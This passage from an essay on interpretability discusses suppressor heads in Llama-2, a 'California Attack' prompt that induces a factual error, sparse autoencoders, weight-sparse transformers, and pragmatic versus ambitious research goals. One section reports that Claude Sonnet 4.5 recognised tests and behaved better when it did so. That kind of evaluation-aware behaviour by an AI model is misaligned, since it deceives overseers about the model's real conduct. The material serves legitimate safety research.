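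Researchers would have to look inside stronger models to learn whether they use simpler mechanisms. The larger Llama-2 models need about as many components to suppress a word as the smallest does, so the count doesn't suggest that they do. The team didn't examine what the heads of the 70B model attend to, so its individual components might still follow cleaner rules. But a model could also improve by learning more exceptions to a crude rule, so better performance doesn't require a simpler mechanism.

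### Are heads and MLPs the wrong units?

The other possibility is that the researchers divided the model into the wrong parts, which they call working in the wrong "basis". They compare this to translating compiled code back into the wrong programming language. A clear Haskell program that is compiled and then decompiled into C++ may work correctly but be very hard to read.

Heads and MLPs may likewise be the wrong parts to study. Suppose a model has one mechanism that makes forbidden words less likely and another that does the same for words it has just used, and two heads each carry part of both. A researcher studying the heads would see two dissimilar components with mixed behaviour, and would have to separate the mechanisms to see the two simple rules.

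Sparse autoencoder features were supposed to be better units of analysis. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe mixed results from their team at Google DeepMind, which spent much of 2024 on the method. They had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The features were more useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as signs of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. Larger autoencoders also pick up concepts that smaller ones miss, so what an autoencoder leaves unexplained isn't just noise.

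Features also describe a model's internal state better than they describe its rules. In their review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an autoencoder may reproduce an internal vector accurately without computing it the way the model does. A feature for "California" could show that the concept is present, but it wouldn't by itself explain why a suppressor head attends to it.

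Another approach is to train models that are easier to analyze. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most weights forced to zero, so each part connects to few others. It reports that the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models with a comparable training loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient. Adding more connections could make a circuit as accurate as desired, so here too a more accurate explanation is a longer one.

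Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares these results with the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small. That circuit includes more than two dozen heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and leaves out the MLPs. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But Gao notes that this compares an existing model with new ones trained to be interpretable. Randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits.

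The more recent *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights of dense models. It also reports that a large fraction of all the weights are explainable, but this includes the zeros, which need no real explanation, so the figure for non-zero weights is better evidence.

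Sparse models have better units to analyze, but they don't show that Llama-2 has a simple mechanism. A sparse model might learn a clean rule for banning words and never fall for the California Attack. That would show that a network can do the task simply, but Llama-2 might still do it in a complicated way.

Researchers can connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between their internal vectors. Gao suggests this could help explain small parts of existing models. The forbidden fact task would be a hard test of this method, because the sparse circuit would have to reproduce Llama-2's mistake about the Golden Gate Bridge as well as its average suppression of the forbidden word.

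### Should understanding serve a use?

In their post, the researchers also advise against treating understanding as the final goal. They imagine someone at a company who claims to have a full mechanistic explanation of a model. When asked why a certain prompt gets past the model's safety training, this person recites every computation that leads to the model's answer. The account is accurate but doesn't help anyone make the model safer. The researchers recommend deciding at the start of a project what an explanation should help people do. Otherwise, people may prefer methods that produce attractive explanations of easy cases.

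Two years later, Nanda and colleagues made a similar case for what they call pragmatic interpretability. Their team had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now tests its work on proxy tasks, measurable problems in today's models that stand in for a larger safety goal.

Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Doing this didn't require a complete account of how the model recognises a test. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that such a vector could contain concepts that cause bad behaviour, though they doubt that this happened here.

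Nanda and colleagues think networks have some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. This resembles what Wang and colleagues found in Llama-2, but Nanda and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion, that researchers can use the legible structure and try to limit the damage from the rest. They also accept a correct, falsifiable prediction as a test of understanding. The California Attack passes that test, though this does not settle whether the attack matters for safety.

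Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks but admits it may not be possible. A model's behaviour alone may not reveal whether it is secretly working against its users. Understanding why a safety method works also makes it easier to tell whether it will still work on future models. Gao compares such understanding to using a debugger to see what code is doing, instead of printing a few values and guessing.

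According to Gao, every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, so researchers should start with weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve. That is a sensible way to measure progress, but it doesn't show that any method will ever pass the strictest tests.

A commenter on Gao's essay argues that full understanding is unattainable because a model takes in more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind. To be certain of even one answer about the model, a person would have to rule out any hidden structure that could change that answer. The commenter once hoped that approximate arguments would be enough, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make them difficult in practice. Suppressor heads are therefore part of the case against ambitious interpretability, as well as an example of how far partial understanding can go.

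Barez and colleagues see value in both approaches. In their judgement, pragmatic work produces benefits sooner and is easier to apply to large models, while ambitious work is more robust to deception by the model. Nobody has yet achieved the complete understanding of a frontier model that ambitious work aims for.

Their warning about partial explanations applies to the attack. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and find no mechanism for deception, the other 70% could still contain one. Similarly, someone who tested L27H29 only on prompts that forbid "California" could easily conclude that it attends to the word because of the ban.

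Barez and colleagues also give an example of how explanations can improve. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn group operations, a type of abstract arithmetic. A 2024 study called that account incomplete and proposed another. A 2025 study then found gaps in both and combined them in a broader explanation. So an explanation that seems complete may be partial, and mechanisms that look different may have something in common. Wang and colleagues' failure to find a simple account of Llama-2 in one project is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

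Barez and colleagues would let developers deploy a model they don't completely understand if it meets well-defined safety standards, except perhaps in high-stakes uses. A mistake about the Golden Gate Bridge would do little harm in a trivia game. In medicine, engineers would want to know how many other words can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and nobody has published that number even for Llama-2.
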